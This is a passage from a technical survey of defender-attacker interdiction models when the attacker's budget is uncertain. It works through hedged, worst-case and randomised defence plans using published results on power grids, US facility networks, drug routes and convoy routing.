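The planner can find useful values of C by first solving without a cap and noting the resulting plan's loss at r₀. She can then set C just below that loss and solve again, repeating this with each new plan's loss until no plan meets the cap. If plans tie at R in any round, she should keep the one with the smallest loss at r₀.

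Xiang's results for the 38-line grid give three points on such a curve. The defender can protect two lines, and the attacker can cut either three or five. The losses are in megawatts of unmet demand.

| Plan | Three lines cut | Five lines cut |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal plan for three | 194 | 842 |
| Hedged plan | 212 | 648 |
| Worst-case plan | 309 | 617 |

A planner who assumes three cuts and compares only the nominal and worst-case plans would find that the worst-case plan gives up 115 MW of nominal performance to save 225 MW in the worst case. The plan between them saves 194 MW and gives up only 18 MW. Moving from that plan to the worst-case plan saves another 31 MW but gives up 97 MW more, so she would need a strong reason to do it.

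The trade-off curve for the 80-branch grid has a similar bend when the budget may be two or three cuts. Accepting 3.2 MW more loss from two cuts reduces the loss from three cuts by 71 MW. Accepting another 4 MW reduces it by only 9.4 MW more. Xiang computed only three plans for each of these cases, so the full curves may have more points.

Varying the probabilities instead of the cap, as Xiang does in steps of 0.1, also produces a range of plans, but it can miss useful compromises. For example, it misses one of the three plans for the fuel network with four units to spend. If the attacker will make either two attacks or five, the plan with one new link never has the lowest expected cost, whatever probabilities the planner gives to the two budgets. But if she caps the two-attack cost at $46, she rules out protecting four links, and the plan with one new link is the better of the remaining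 two against five attacks.

### Efficient plans

With more than two budgets, the planner needs a more general way to rule out bad plans. A plan is efficient if no other plan does at least as well against every budget and better against at least one. She can reject an inefficient plan without knowing how likely each budget is.

In another of Xiang's cases, the defender can protect three lines and the attacker can cut between two and five. One plan minimises the expected loss when the probabilities of two, three, four and five cuts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The others are nominal plans for each number of cuts. The losses, again in megawatts, are:

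| Plan | Two cut | Three cut | Four cut | Five cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | 136 | 180 | 342 | 648 |
| Nominal for two | 71 | 309 | 387 | 648 |
| Nominal for three | 136 | 180 | 516 | 842 |
| Nominal for four | 136 | 309 | 322 | 648 |
| Nominal for five | 136 | 309 | 387 | 448 |

The nominal plan for three cuts isn't efficient. The plan with the lowest expected loss does equally well against two and three cuts, so switching to it doesn't increase the loss even for a planner who is sure of three. It loses 174 MW less against four cuts and 194 MW less against five.

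Holzmann and Smith (2019), in *Shortest path interdiction problem with arc improvement recourse*, study an interdictor who lengthens some arcs of a network before her opponent shortens others and takes the shortest route to his destination. She knows everything except how many arcs he can shorten. Holzmann and Smith treat the route length for each possible number as a separate objective and look for a complete set of efficient plans, with at least one for every efficient combination of route lengths.

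*Network Interdiction under Uncertainty* (Holzmann, 2019) gives a small example in which the planner wants routes to be long and can lengthen three arcs, while the adversary can improve one arc or none. There are two efficient outcomes. In one, the route length is 55 if the adversary can't improve an arc and 27 if he can. In the other, the lengths are 46 and 28. Planning for the larger budget therefore gains 1 unit if he can improve an arc but loses 9 if he can't. It could lose 13, because another plan gives lengths of 42 and 28, which ties for best when he can improve an arc.

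To compute these plans, Holzmann first turns the opponent's two decisions, which route to take and which arcs to improve, into a single shortest-route problem. He stacks copies of the network in layers, one for each number of improvements made so far. Travelling along an arc within a layer means using it as it is, while moving up a layer along the way means improving it. If the opponent can make at most four improvements, the layered network has five times as many nodes and fifteen times as many arcs as the original.

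Holzmann's algorithm extends the idea of a cap to search for efficient plans. Each step takes a set of performance thresholds, one for each budget, and looks for a plan that beats them all. If there is one, the algorithm records an efficient plan and creates new sets, each with one threshold raised to what that plan achieved for that budget. If there isn't, it drops the set. It stops when no sets are left.

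Holzmann tested the method on 980 random networks with 100 to 250 nodes, four interdictions and at most six improvements. It took 39 seconds on average and 455 at most, and over 90 per cent of the networks had more than one efficient outcome. The lengths and the effects of each action were random, so this is weak evidence of how often real networks have such conflicts. Network structure clearly matters as well. Holzmann also tested 100 series-parallel networks, which consist of pieces joined end to end or side by side, and 56 of them had only one efficient outcome, so a single plan was best for every budget.

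The number of objectives limits the general method. On ten series-parallel networks where the opponent could make up to 50 improvements, it solved none within half an hour. A specialised algorithm that solves the pieces of a network and then combines their efficient plans solved nine. One of these networks had 80 efficient outcomes, more than most planners would want to choose between.

### Limits on regret

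A planner who wants one plan instead of a long list can set a limit on relative regret. Snyder and Daskin (2006), in *Stochastic p-Robust Location Problems*, minimise expected cost while requiring the plan to stay within a chosen percentage of the best possible result in every scenario. They call this percentage p. With α in its place, since p already has other meanings here, the problem for uncertain budgets is to

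minimise Σ_r p_r · W_r(z) subject to W_r(z) ≤ (1 + α) · W*_r for every r.

With no limit α on maximum relative regret, the method gives the plan with the lowest expected loss. Lowering α step by step gives plans with smaller maximum relative regret and usually a higher expected loss. The smallest α that any plan can meet gives the minimax relative regret plan.

Snyder and Daskin developed the method for choosing where to open facilities when demand and transport costs are uncertain. Their models have no attacker, but the method applies directly to interdiction because each possible budget can be treated as a scenario. In the covering model, each limit again becomes a list of strikes that the plan must cover.

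A limit of 100 per cent excludes none of the five plans in the last table, so the planner keeps the one with an expected loss of 282.8 MW. If she tightens the limit to 90 per cent, only the nominal plan for two cuts remains, and the expected loss rises to 326.5 MW. None of the five meets a limit below about 72 per cent.

The smallest attack causes this jump. All the plans except the nominal one for two cuts lose 136 MW to it instead of 71, a relative regret of 92 per cent, although the difference is only 65 MW. Snyder and Daskin note that the limits can instead apply to absolute regret, or differ between scenarios. If the planner allows up to 150 MW of absolute regret, she chooses the nominal plan for five cuts, with an expected loss of 319.5 MW. So she needs to decide which kind of regret matters to her before she sets a limit.

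If the limits are too tight, there may be no plan that satisfies them, and checking whether one exists can be hard. Snyder and Daskin prove that for one of their location problems, this check is NP-hard with two or more scenarios.

The calculation is much easier when the defender can divide her effort freely, as in the encryption problem that Kouam and colleagues study. Once they have solved the attacker's problem for each budget, the defender's result is a weighted average of known values, and a linear programme can find the division of effort that minimises her largest regret.

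### The value of knowing the budget

The same table of losses puts a price on better intelligence. If the planner could learn the budget before choosing her targets, she would always use the nominal plan for it, and her expected loss would be Σ_r p_r · W*_r. The value of knowing the budget is the difference between this and the expected loss of the best hedged plan:

min over z of Σ_r p_r · W_r(z) − Σ_r p_r · W*_r.

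Liberatore and colleagues already compute the second term, because it is their lower bound on the expected loss.

For Xiang's grid with three protected lines, knowing the attacker's budget in advance would reduce the expected loss by 41 MW, from 282.8 MW to 241.8 MW. Given the defender's probabilities, no report on the attacker's strength could reduce the expected loss by more than that. A report that may be wrong would reduce it by less, and one that arrives after the defender has protected the lines would not help with this decision.

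The value equals the hedged plan's expected regret, so she can also break it down by budget. A budget of two cuts contributes 13 MW, three cuts nothing, four cuts 8 MW and five cuts 20 MW. Almost half the value therefore comes from a five-line attack that she considers only 10 per cent likely. Learning only whether the attacker can cut five lines would be worth at least 20 MW to her, while learning only whether the number is exactly three might be worth little, since her plan is already the best one for three.

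A worst-case planner would value only reports that lower the largest possible budget. Reliable news that the attacker can't cut five lines would reduce the loss she has to plan for from 448 MW to 322 MW.

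## How often does hedging change the plan in tested cases, and by how much?

In most published tests, the hedged plan protects at least one target that the plan for a single assumed budget leaves out. The extra loss from ignoring the uncertainty ranges from nothing to about 30 per cent. Many of the changes in targets don't affect the loss, because several plans perform equally well, so the number of changes is a poor measure of how much hedging matters.

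### Nine American systems

Liberatore and colleagues tested their facility model on the 263 largest US cities in the 2000 census. They created nine systems by placing 40, 50 or 60 facilities where they would serve the cities best if nobody attacked, and letting the defender protect 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the facilities.

The attacker could strike up to four sites. In one set of tests, the probabilities of one, two, three and four attacks were 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, so the expected number was three. The other set reversed these probabilities, so the expected number was two. The nominal plan assumes the expected number of attacks. For each system, the table shows how much the nominal plan's expected loss exceeds that of the plan with the smallest expected loss.

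| Sites | Sites protected | Larger attacks likelier (plan for three) | Smaller attacks likelier (plan for two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | same plan | 1.96% |
| 40 | 6 | same plan | 7.44% |
| 40 | 8 | different plan, 0.00% | same plan |
| 50 | 5 | 1.11% | 0.80% |
| 50 | 8 | same plan | 1.11% |
| 50 | 10 | 1.02% | 5.94% |
| 60 | 6 | same plan | 0.93% |
| 60 | 9 | 5.40% | same plan |
| 60 | 12 | 13.86% | 3.18% |

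The two plans are identical in four of the nine systems when larger attacks are more likely, and in two of the nine when smaller attacks are more likely. The average extra loss is almost the same in both cases, at 2.38 and 2.37 per cent.

The number of targets that change is a poor guide to how much the expected loss changes. With 50 sites and eight protected, the plan for two attacks shares only three of its eight targets with the hedged plan, but its expected loss is 1.11 per cent higher. With 60 sites and 12 protected, the plan for three attacks shares nine of its 12 targets with the hedged plan, and its expected loss is 13.86 per cent higher.

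That last figure understates how much worse the plan for three does when the number of attacks is not three. When three attacks come, that plan is at least as good as the hedged plan, so all its extra expected loss must come from the other cases, which have a combined probability of 70 per cent. In those cases, the plan for three must therefore do worse on average by at least 20 per cent of the hedged plan's expected loss.

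These percentages are shares of a total distance that includes ordinary travel. If ordinary travel made up half the total, an extra 2.4 per cent overall would be an extra 4.8 per cent of the distance the attacks caused.

### Wrong probabilities did less harm than a single number

Liberatore and colleagues also tested hedging with the wrong probabilities. Across a wider set of US cases, with the maximum number of attacks between two and five, they scored plans made for one set of probabilities with those probabilities reversed.

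When the planner wrongly thought smaller attacks were likelier, her expected loss was 0.60 per cent higher on average than it could have been, and at most 5.14 per cent higher. When she wrongly thought larger attacks were likelier, it was 0.38 per cent higher on average and at most 2.00 per cent higher. Overestimating the size of attacks therefore raised her expected loss less than underestimating it, as in the British tests.

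The mistakes did so little harm partly because the hedged plan is the same under both sets of probabilities in eight of the table's nine systems. The exception is the system with 60 sites, nine of them protected. Even a planner who gives four attacks a probability of 10 per cent has to consider what four attacks would do, which a planner who assumes exactly two never does.

The same nine systems suggest a simple rule for planners who can't solve the full problem, which is to plan for one more attack than the expected number. When smaller attacks were more likely, the expected number was two. The plan for three attacks was the best hedged plan in at least four systems, and the plan for two attacks was the best in two. Nine systems on one map are too few to establish a general rule, and the plan for three attacks may have done badly in some of the other systems.

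### Los Angeles or Chicago

In one case, the planner protects four of 40 sites against up to three attacks. Both hedged plans protect New York, Phoenix and Hayward, California. They differ only in the fourth site, which is Los Angeles if larger attacks are more likely and Chicago if smaller attacks are more likely.

With Chicago protected, the worst strike on three sites destroys Los Angeles, San Diego and Anaheim. Customers who lose one of these sites can use another nearby, but losing all three leaves all of southern California far from any site. Protecting Los Angeles instead prevents this. The attacker's best single target is then Chicago, the best pair is Chicago and Dallas, and the best three are Dallas, San Antonio and Houston.

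Los Angeles matters most in a large attack, but Chicago matters most in a small one, even though Los Angeles is one of the country's biggest cities.

When the plan protects Chicago, the attacker's best targets also change completely with his budget. He would strike Dallas alone, both Seattle and Portland, or the three Californian cities.

### A site that every nominal plan protects

It seems safe to assume that a target belongs in the hedged plan if it is in the best plan for every budget. Liberatore and colleagues found a counterexample in the US data, with 40 sites, six of them protected, and either one or two attacks. Two attacks were twice as likely as one. The plans, with sites identified by number, were:

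| Plan | Sites protected |
|---|---|
| Nominal plan for one attack | 1, 3, 6, 8, 23, 154 |
| Nominal plan for two attacks | 1, 3, 6, 23, 28, 154 |
| Hedged plan | 1, 3, 6, 8, 24, 154 |

Site 23 is in both nominal plans but not in the hedged one. Requiring the hedged plan to include every site that the nominal plans share raises the expected loss by 0.137 per cent.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose destroying site D causes a loss of 10, E a loss of 4 and F a loss of 3. Destroying G or H alone causes no loss. But F and G back each other up, so destroying both causes a loss of 30, and destroying both E and H causes a loss of 11. Otherwise, losses add together. The defender can protect two sites.

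| Sites protected | Loss from one attack | Loss from two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 3 | 30 |
| E and F | 10 | 10 |
| D and F | 4 | 11 |

The best plan against one attack protects D and E, and the best against two protects E and F. If one and two attacks are equally likely, protecting D and F (or D and G) gives an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 10 for E and F and 16.5 for D and E. Site E is in both nominal plans because it is the second priority in each, after D against one attack and after F against two. A planner who allows for both possibilities protects the two first priorities, D and F, and has nothing left for E.

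Something similar may explain site 23, but the paper doesn't give the losses for each number of attacks. A tie between equally good plans could also explain it. For two attacks on this same system, Liberatore and colleagues elsewhere list a different best plan, with site 24 in place of site 28. If both lists are right, those two plans are equally good. There may also be a best plan for one or two attacks that leaves out site 23.

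### A site that no nominal plan protects

The opposite can happen too. Liberatore and colleagues scattered 250 points at random, with almost equal demand at each, specifically to look for cases that would break their shortcuts. In one case there were 30 sites, three of them protected, and up to three attacks, with smaller attacks likelier. The nominal plans were:

- 191, 221 and 238 for one attack
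- 103, 191 and 238 for two attacks
- 31, 103 and 191 for three attacks

The hedged plan protects sites 115, 191 and 238. Site 115 isn't in any of the nominal plans or in the attacker's best response to any of them. If the planner can use only sites that appear in those plans and responses, her expected loss is 0.220 per cent higher. When she protects four sites and the attacker can make up to four attacks, the hedged plan again includes site 115 and none of the nominal plans do. Limiting her to sites from the nominal plans raises her expected loss by 0.253 per cent in this case.

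Here too, the solver returned only one best plan for each number of attacks. The hedged plan matches both except that it has site 115 where the one-attack plan has 221 and the two-attack plan has 103. If it ties with either, site 115 does belong to a nominal plan, and hedging only means choosing the right plan from those that tie.

These cases matter more for the theory than for practice, because the losses are tiny.

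### Larger differences on a power grid

The differences are larger in Xiang's tests on power grids. Xiang and Wang also published the model in 2019 as *An Improved Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Transmission Line Defense Considering Offensive Resource Uncertainties*.

On the 38-line grid with two lines protected, Xiang assigned a probability of 60 per cent to three cuts and 40 per cent to five. The hedged plan protects lines 14–16 and 16–19, named by the points they connect, and has an expected loss of 386.4 MW. The nominal plan for three cuts protects 15–21 and 20–23, and its expected loss is 453.2 MW, 17 per cent more than the hedged plan's. The worst-case plan protects 9–12 and 12–23, and its expected loss is 432.2 MW, 12 per cent more than the hedged plan's. No line appears in more than one of the three plans.

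On the 80-branch grid, Xiang assigned probabilities of 80 per cent to two cuts and 20 per cent to three. Expected loss was 27 per cent higher under the nominal plan for two cuts than under the hedged plan, but only 3 per cent higher under the worst-case plan. Worst-case planning was therefore almost as good as hedging with the right probabilities on this grid, but clearly worse on the other.

These percentages look much bigger than the American ones, but the measures differ. Xiang counts only the electricity that customers lose, which would be zero without an attack.

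In the case with three protected lines and between two and five cuts, the expected number of cuts was 3.4. The nominal plans for two, three, four and five cuts had expected losses 15, 31, 11 and 13 per cent higher, respectively, than the hedged plan. The plan for three cuts, the number nearest the average, was therefore the worst of the four.

Much of that 31 per cent is due to an unlucky choice between tied plans, since the hedged plan does just as well against three cuts.

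### Worst-case plans against nominal plans

Xiang's results also allow a direct comparison of worst-case and nominal plans, which the American and British studies don't provide. For each case, the table gives the extra loss from using the worst-case plan instead of the nominal one if the assumed number of cuts is right, and the reduction in loss if the largest number occurs. If only these two numbers are possible, the worst-case plan has the lower expected loss when the probability of the largest number exceeds the value in the last column.

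| Grid | Lines protected | Cuts assumed | Largest number of cuts | Price (MW) | Gain (MW) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 lines | 2 | 3 | 5 | 115 | 225 | 34% |
| 38 lines | 3 | 2 | 5 | 65 | 200 | 25% |
| 38 lines | 3 | 3 | 5 | 129 | 394 | 25% |
| 38 lines | 3 | 4 | 5 | 65 | 200 | 25% |
| 80 branches | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7.2 | 80.4 | 8% |

In every row, the gain is at least about twice the loss. The third row makes the worst-case plan look better than it otherwise would, because it compares it with the worse of the tied plans for three cuts. Against the better one, the gain falls to 200 MW and the break-even probability rises to 39 per cent.

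A planner who thinks the largest attack has a one-in-ten chance would therefore keep the nominal plan on the 38-line grid but switch to the worst-case plan on the 80-branch grid. Another option, such as one of the hedged plans above, may be better than either.

### Changing the probabilities changed the list more than the loss

In Xiang's next test on the 38-line grid, the defender could protect three lines and the attacker could make either three or five cuts. Xiang raised the probability of three cuts from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, and the list of protected lines changed in seven of the ten steps. Xiang concluded that the defence is sometimes sensitive to small changes in the probabilities.

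From 0 to 60 per cent, the solver returned three different defences, but all three led to the same losses. Against each, the attacker's best response was to cut the same three lines or the same five, none of them protected.

Above 60 per cent, the attacker's best three-line attack is also the same for every defence. The plans chosen at 70 and 80 per cent must therefore also tie against five cuts, because otherwise one of them would have been better at both probabilities. At 100 per cent, the solver gave five cuts no weight and chose a plan that does worse against them.

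That leaves one real change in the best defence, which happens as the probability of three cuts rises from 60 to 70 per cent. The best defence before the change loses 309 MW to three cuts and 448 MW to five, while the one after it loses 180 MW and 648 MW. The two have the same expected loss when the probability of three cuts is about 61 per cent. A planner whose estimate is well away from that figure doesn't need a more precise one.

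Line 14–16 is in every plan in this sweep except the last. It is also in every hedged plan when Xiang assumes two to five cuts are possible and varies the number of protected lines from one to five. The other choices are less stable. Line 20–23 is in the plan for two protected lines but not three, and line 2–6 is in the plan for four but not five.

Protecting five lines instead of four even increases the loss from two cuts. The planner minimises expected loss, so she accepts a worse result against two cuts in return for better results against larger attacks.

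### Adding uncertain wind power

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience Improving Strategy for Power Systems With High Wind Power Penetration*, extended this kind of model to a modified version of Xiang's 38-line grid that has six wind farms, whose output may differ from the forecast. The defender minimises the cost of protecting lines plus the expected cost of running the grid after an attack, including the cost of cutting customers off. That total includes the cost of ordinary generation, so percentage differences look smaller than Xiang's.

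In their main comparison, the defender can protect four lines, and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of making three cuts and a 40 per cent chance of making five. They report an expected cost of $91,273 for the hedged plan and $95,419 for the worst-case plan, and conclude that hedging is better. But the $95,419 figure assumes that five cuts are certain. Against five cuts, running the grid costs $93,819 under the worst-case plan and $120,204 under the hedged plan. They don't report what the worst-case plan costs against three cuts.

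This result also has a more serious problem. In another test, Du and colleagues kept the grid, number of protected lines, wind allowance and 60–40 split the same, but let the attacker make four or five cuts. The best expected cost against this stronger attacker was only $82,663. Three cuts can't do more harm than four, so the same plan's expected cost against three or five cuts would be no more than $82,663. The supposedly best plan for that case, at $91,273, is at least 10 per cent worse. Their algorithm stops within 1 per cent of the optimum, which is far too little to explain the gap. So this comparison isn't good evidence about what hedging saves.

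In a second case, with three protected lines and between one and four cuts, the hedged plan protects lines 9, 23 and 28, which doesn't match the nominal plan for any number of cuts. But the attacker's best single cut is line 11 under all five plans, and his best two or three cuts are the same under the hedged plan as under the nominal plan for that number. If Du and colleagues found the worst attacks correctly, hedging costs nothing extra against one, two or three cuts, apart from the $400 for a third line that the one-cut plan doesn't protect. The nominal plan could otherwise be better only against four cuts.

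They also varied the probabilities of four and five cuts in nine steps. Every plan protected lines 9, 23 and 28, but the fourth line varied among 25, 26, 32 and 33. The expected cost fell by the same amount at each step, as it would if one plan had been used throughout, so the choice of the fourth line made no difference to that cost.

On a larger grid with 120 lines, the attacker could make two cuts or four. When Du and colleagues assumed the worst wind conditions, planning only for four cuts protected the same four lines as hedging between two and four. Their full model gave a slightly different set of lines and reduced the expected cost by about 5 per cent, but that reduction came from treating the wind less pessimistically.

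### Assumed attackers

None of these tests uses data on how many targets real attackers could hit. Liberatore and colleagues chose two simple sets of probabilities that point in opposite directions. Xiang supposes that a security agency has estimated the number of terrorists, and uses an invented figure for that estimate. Du and colleagues say that a grid operator could base the probabilities on past attacks, but don't do so themselves.

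Both power-grid studies mention real attacks, including the one that cut electricity in several parts of Ukraine in December 2015. Du and colleagues also describe an attack on power lines in Pakistan in January 2015, which affected 140 million people. Neither study uses these events to decide how many cuts are plausible. A few such events wouldn't be enough to establish the probabilities, but they could be used to check whether two to five cuts is a sensible range.

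The tests are also not fully independent. The nine American systems share one map and one list of cities. Xiang's main cases and most of Du and colleagues' cases use versions of the same 1979 test grid. If that grid has an unusual number of tied plans, it will affect the results of both studies.

Every test also assumes that the attacker finds his best response and that all his attacks succeed, so the results measure only how well a plan does inside the model. Nobody has compared hedged and nominal plans using what attackers actually did.

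### Real data, but a different uncertainty

Gupta and colleagues used some real data in their study of drug routes through Central America, but the uncertainty in that study is about the network, not the adversary's budget.

They started from an existing model with 156 locations and 1,006 possible links between Colombia and Mexico, and from estimates of drug flows through 22 regions. They generated 2,560 versions of the network with different links and capacities, because the model's links had little justification and no capacities. They kept the 230 versions whose regional flows were within 50 per cent of the estimates on average. This loose fit reflects how little anyone knows about these routes.

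The best plans for different networks overlapped little when the interdictor could block only a few locations, and the overlap rose steadily as the budget grew. Gupta and colleagues measured overlap as the number of locations two plans share divided by the number that appear in either. A core group of locations stayed useful across many networks and budgets.

The single robust plan for all 230 networks did best when the budget was small. The remaining flow was then within the range achieved by the best plans for the individual networks. Gupta and colleagues call this near-optimal, but the networks are very different, so a plan could fall within that range and still be well short of the best for a particular network. They leave comparisons with plans based on a single network to future work, so the study doesn't measure how much the robust plan improves on those plans.

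With larger budgets, the interdictor lost more by using the single robust plan instead of the best plan for each network, even though those best plans had more blocking locations in common.

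## Does randomising the defence reduce the need to hedge?

So far the planner has chosen one list of targets, and the adversary has seen it. She could instead choose probabilities for several lists and draw one at random each day. The adversary may learn the probabilities, perhaps by watching for weeks, but he doesn't learn the day's draw before he acts. He therefore picks the response that does the most harm on average. A fixed plan is a random plan that gives one list a probability of 1, so the best random plan is never worse on average than the best fixed one.

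With a randomised defence, the planner hedges by shifting some of the probability of protection from targets that matter in small attacks to targets that matter in large ones, rather than by replacing one list of defended targets with another.

### The best mix against one attack and against two

Take the example with sites A, B1, B2 and C again, in which the defender can protect one site. Against one attack, suppose she protects A with probability a and C with probability 1 − a. A strike on A then costs her 20(1 − a) on average, and a strike on C costs 5a. She does best to make these equal:

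20(1 − a) = 5a, which gives a = 0.8.

Either strike then costs her 4 on average, compared with 5 under the best fixed plan.

Against two attacks, the defender should protect A with probability a and B1 otherwise. If the attacker hits B1 and B2, he causes a loss of 30 whenever she has protected A, so the average loss is 30a. If he hits A and C, the average loss is 20(1 − a) + 5. The two are equal at a = 0.5, where the average loss is 15, compared with 25 for the best fixed plan.

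The table shows how these two mixes, and one in between, do against each number of attacks.

| Mix | Average loss from one attack | Average loss from two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A 80%, C 20% | 4 | 30 |
| A 75%, B1 25% | 5 | 22.5 |
| A 50%, B1 50% | 10 | 15 |

Randomising lowers the worst loss from 25 to 15, but hedging still increases the loss if only one attack comes. In that case, a defender who uses the two-attack mix loses 10 instead of 4. If she uses the one-attack mix and two attacks come, she loses 30 instead of 15. Hedging therefore increases the loss by 6 if one attack comes and reduces it by 15 if two come. With fixed plans, the increase was 15 and the reduction was 5.

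Randomising therefore makes hedging worthwhile here at a lower probability of two attacks. The defender should switch to the middle mix once that probability passes about 12 per cent, and to the last mix once it passes 40 per cent, whereas with fixed plans the threshold was 75 per cent. A defender who used to protect A every day can switch to the middle mix and do just as well against one attack and better against two.

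Randomising can also create a need to hedge where none existed, as dividing the defence did in the earlier example with sites worth 10 and 6.

### How much secrecy can be worth

*On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) studies an interdictor who cuts Γ links to reduce the flow through a network. The interdictor can choose the links at random, and the user must route traffic knowing only the probabilities. The paper proves that the best fixed plan lets through at most Γ + 1 times as much flow as the best random plan does on average, and that no smaller factor holds for every network.

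One of their examples shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 100 links of capacity 1 lead from the source to a junction, and five links of unlimited capacity lead from there to the destination. The interdictor can cut four links. If the user knows which links are cut, cutting four of the five large ones achieves nothing, because all the traffic takes the fifth. Her best fixed plan is then to cut four small links, which leaves a flow of 96. If she instead cuts four large links at random, the user has to guess which one is still open, and the average flow falls to 20.

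Bertsimas and colleagues also proved that the best random plan does as well, on average, as an interdictor who could see the user's routes before choosing her cuts. But seeing the routes wouldn't help her if all the traffic always crosses one bridge, because she should cut that bridge every time.

Γ here is the planner's own limit, so the theorem gives an upper bound on the value of secrecy but does not show how much the planner loses by hedging against an uncertain r.

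### Several attackers

In some inspection problems, one mix is best for a whole range of attack budgets. Suppose an inspector has one sensor and three districts with 10, 6 and 4 pipelines, and she wants to minimise the number of undetected attacks. If she puts the sensor in each district a third of the time, she misses two-thirds of the attacks on average, wherever they occur. She can't do better if the attacker spreads his attacks evenly over the districts, which he can do with up to 12 attacks. So she doesn't need to know his budget if it is within that limit.

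With 15 attacks, the adversary can no longer spread them evenly across the three districts, because the smallest has only four pipelines. The inspector should then ignore that district and divide her time between the other two, which lowers the average number of missed attacks from 10 to 9.5.

*Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) proves a general result of this kind: a mix that is best against one attack remains best against more, up to a limit. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) extends the result to sensors of differing quality, and concludes that an inspector who knows only that the number of attacks is below the limit can plan as if there will be only one.

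This works because every missed attack counts the same. The problem returns when nodes back each other up. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) gives an example with a network of 20 nodes. The defender loses 39 if either node 1 or node 2 is knocked out alone, but 238 if both are, because the network splits. For nodes 3 and 4, the losses are 75 for either one alone and 142 for both. She can guard either the first pair or the second. She should guard the first pair 63 per cent of the time, but if she adds up the separate losses instead of using the true ones, she guards it only 34 per cent of the time.

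Wang and Shroff present this as the loss from ignoring dependence between targets, but the same figures also apply to an uncertain budget. The 34 per cent mix is better against an attacker who can hit only one node. Using the 63 per cent mix against him raises the defender's average loss by about 21, but against two attacks it lowers her average loss by about 68.

A patroller who responds to alarms has a harder problem, because she must decide whether to answer the first alarm or wait for a more important one. De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, prove that misjudging the number of attackers by one, in either direction, can make her lose almost everything she could have saved. If she overestimates the number, she may hold back for an attack that never comes. This is a reason not to plan for the largest budget, but it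 depends on her being able to react during the attack, which a defender who builds walls in advance can't do.

They also tested a rule for a patroller who knows nothing about how many attackers there are, which is to toss a coin at each alarm to decide whether to go. With ten attackers, in the hard cases they constructed, this rule saved 22 per cent of what a fully informed patroller would save. No rule without randomness could guarantee more than 11 per cent. The advantage disappears as the number of attackers grows.

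### Convoys and the wrong budget

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) provides the most direct test of random plans against an uncertain budget. The planner sends a vehicle through a road network while an adversary with a limited budget attacks roads and bridges. Both sides choose at the same time, but this makes little difference to the comparison with earlier examples because, when one side's loss is the other's gain, the best mix is the same whether or not the adversary knows the probabilities (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*).

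Černý and colleagues find the mix by adding routes and attacks only as needed, much as in column-and-constraint generation. They computed a mix for each adversary budget from 1 to 6 on real road maps of southern California and eastern Ukraine, then tested every mix against every budget. The table shows the vehicle's chance of getting through, in per cent, for the mixes built for the smallest and largest budgets.

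| Route | Mix for 1, budget is 1 | Mix for 6, budget is 1 | Mix for 1, budget is 6 | Mix for 6, budget is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 90 | 86 | 38 | 70 |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 75 | 64 | 26 | 29 |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 88 | 90 | 42 | 71 |

On the first and third routes, planning for an adversary budget of 6 loses little or nothing if the budget is actually 1, and gains about 30 percentage points if it is 6. On the second route, it loses 11 points if the budget is 1 and gains only 3 if it is 6, probably because bottlenecks leave the planner few ways around an attack.

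Randomising mattered even more than getting the budget right. Against a budget of 6, the best fixed routes that Černý and colleagues tried got through 10, 2 and 20 per cent of the time. Even the mixes built for a budget of 1 did much better than that. (They compared only the fastest route and one designed to avoid dangerous bridges, so a better fixed route may exist.)

The mix for the largest budget wasn't always a safe choice, though. On the Miramar route, it got through only 57 per cent of the time against a budget of 3, compared with 85 per cent for the mix designed for that budget. The mix for a budget of 2 was never more than 7 percentage points below the best of the six mixes, whatever the adversary's budget. So it can be better to plan for an intermediate budget with random plans too, as it was with fixed plans in the fuel network.

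The Miramar mix for a budget of 1 does slightly better against a budget of 3 than against a budget of 2. This doesn't necessarily break the rule that a larger budget never helps the planner, because both players care about penalty points for attacked roads, which don't exactly match the chance of getting through.

### Protection that the attacker can see

A random plan loses its advantage if the attacker sees the result of the draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one perfect sensor and two routes to different targets. An attacker who sees the sensor takes the other route and always gets through. If the defender places the sensor by a coin toss that the attacker can't see, the defender detects half the attacks on average.

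In the example with A, B1, B2 and C, randomising hurts the defender if the attacker can see which site she has protected. With the one-attack mix, she loses 5 when she draws A and 20 when she draws C, an average of 8, compared with 5 if she always protects A. With the two-attack mix, she loses 27.5 on average, compared with 25 if she always protects B1.

This is a serious objection for fortification. A wall or a buried power line takes months to build and is usually easy to see. The planner can choose its location at random, but can't move it afterwards. Randomising suits patrols and inspections much better, because people can move every day. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two systems in use. ARMOR places checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns air marshals to US flights. De Nittis and Gatti list others for coastguard patrols, ticket checks on the Los Angeles metro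 and inspections of tanneries. A planner could also build walls at the sites that matter for every budget and move patrols among the rest.

Randomising can help even if the attacker sees the draw, as long as the defender is uncertain about something he can't change in response. In the earlier cyber and physical example, the best fixed plan was the reserve site M, with a loss of 6 against either kind of unit. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between X and Y, she loses 0 or 10, an average of 5, whichever unit the attacker has. Seeing the draw doesn't help him unless he can then acquire the other unit.

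Randomising doesn't help with the worst-case loss when budgets run from small to large, since every plan does worst against the largest budget. It can still reduce regret. If the defender protects A with probability 0.75 and B1 with probability 0.25, and the attacker sees which one she protected, her average regret is 3.75 for either number of attacks, compared with a maximum regret of 5 for the best fixed plan. Kouam and colleagues randomise in this way in their encryption model, where the attacker sees which algorithm protects a message before choosing his methods.

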